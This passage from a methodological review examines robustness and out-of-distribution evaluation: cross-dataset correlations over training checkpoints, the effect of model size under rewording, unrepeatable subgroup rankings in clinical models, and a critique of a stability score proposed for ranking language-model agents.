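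Their measure resembles effective robustness, but it follows a single model through its training. At each checkpoint $t$, they predict the score $s_t^d$ on dataset $d$ from the ordinary test score $s_t$, and keep the difference

$$e_t^d = s_t^d - f^d(s_t).$$

They then correlate these differences between pairs of datasets. A positive correlation means that models that do unexpectedly well on one dataset tend to do so on the other.

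They found no consistent pattern. The same two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and the relation was no clearer for larger models. Raw scores alone would have made the results look better, because the largest models did best on most of the datasets. But a model that did well on one dataset could still do poorly on another. OPT-30B, trained on SNLI, was 86.0% accurate on MNLI but 49.7% accurate on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%.

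Scores at chance level also make these correlations hard to interpret. All the OPT models scored close to 50% on PAWS, so the variation there may be mostly noise, which would not correlate with other results. The main results come from fine-tuning on as few as 128 examples, with three runs per model. Boglioni and colleagues also couldn't establish whether the models' earlier training data included the test sets.

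Results differ between benchmarks on whether larger language models are more robust to perturbation. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reworded questions by changing words or sentence structure. When words were changed, larger models lost more accuracy on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU ($r = 0.84$ between size and loss) but less on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension ($r = -0.47$), and on AMEGA, a medical benchmark ($r = -0.67$). Changes to sentence structure gave the same contrast between MMLU ($r = 0.72$) and SQuAD ($r = -0.79$). Raw losses may be misleading, because a small model that is already close to guessing on MMLU has little accuracy to lose. Changing words hardly affected the ranking of the models on MMLU ($\tau = 0.98$).

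### Comparisons that include slices

Slice rankings may not be repeatable, which matters if they are used to predict results on new data. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) looked for groups of patients on which different clinical models disagree. It ranked the groups by how vulnerable they seemed, once on validation data and once on test data. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.032, so they were practically unrelated. The results also varied between hospitals.

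The number of vulnerable groups depended heavily on which models were compared. A random forest and a logistic regression differed on 5.7% of the groups. With five models, at least one pair differed on 42.4%. Five models make ten pairs, and if each pair independently had a 5.7% chance of differing on a group, at least one pair would differ on about 44% of the groups. The pairs aren't independent, but the calculation shows how quickly the count grows as models are added.

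For language-model agents, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes a protocol that uses both slices and perturbations. Testers would rank the agents on all but one group of tasks, such as those about chillers, and check whether the ranking holds on the group left out, such as those about hydraulic pumps. They would also rephrase the tasks, rename equipment and add irrelevant details. A combined score would then reward an agent $c$ for high average performance and penalise it for instability:

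$$PV(c) = \alpha\,\bar{Y}_c - \beta\,\sigma_c - \gamma\,\mathrm{IQR}_c,$$

where $\bar{Y}_c$ is the agent's average score, $\sigma_c$ measures how much its rank changes between the shifted tests, and $\mathrm{IQR}_c$ is the spread of its scores across tasks. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are chosen so that the score agrees as closely as possible with the rankings on the left-out groups and the altered tasks. Those same rankings also enter the score through $\sigma_c$, so good agreement with them would prove little. A fair check would need further groups of tasks that played no part in setting the weights.
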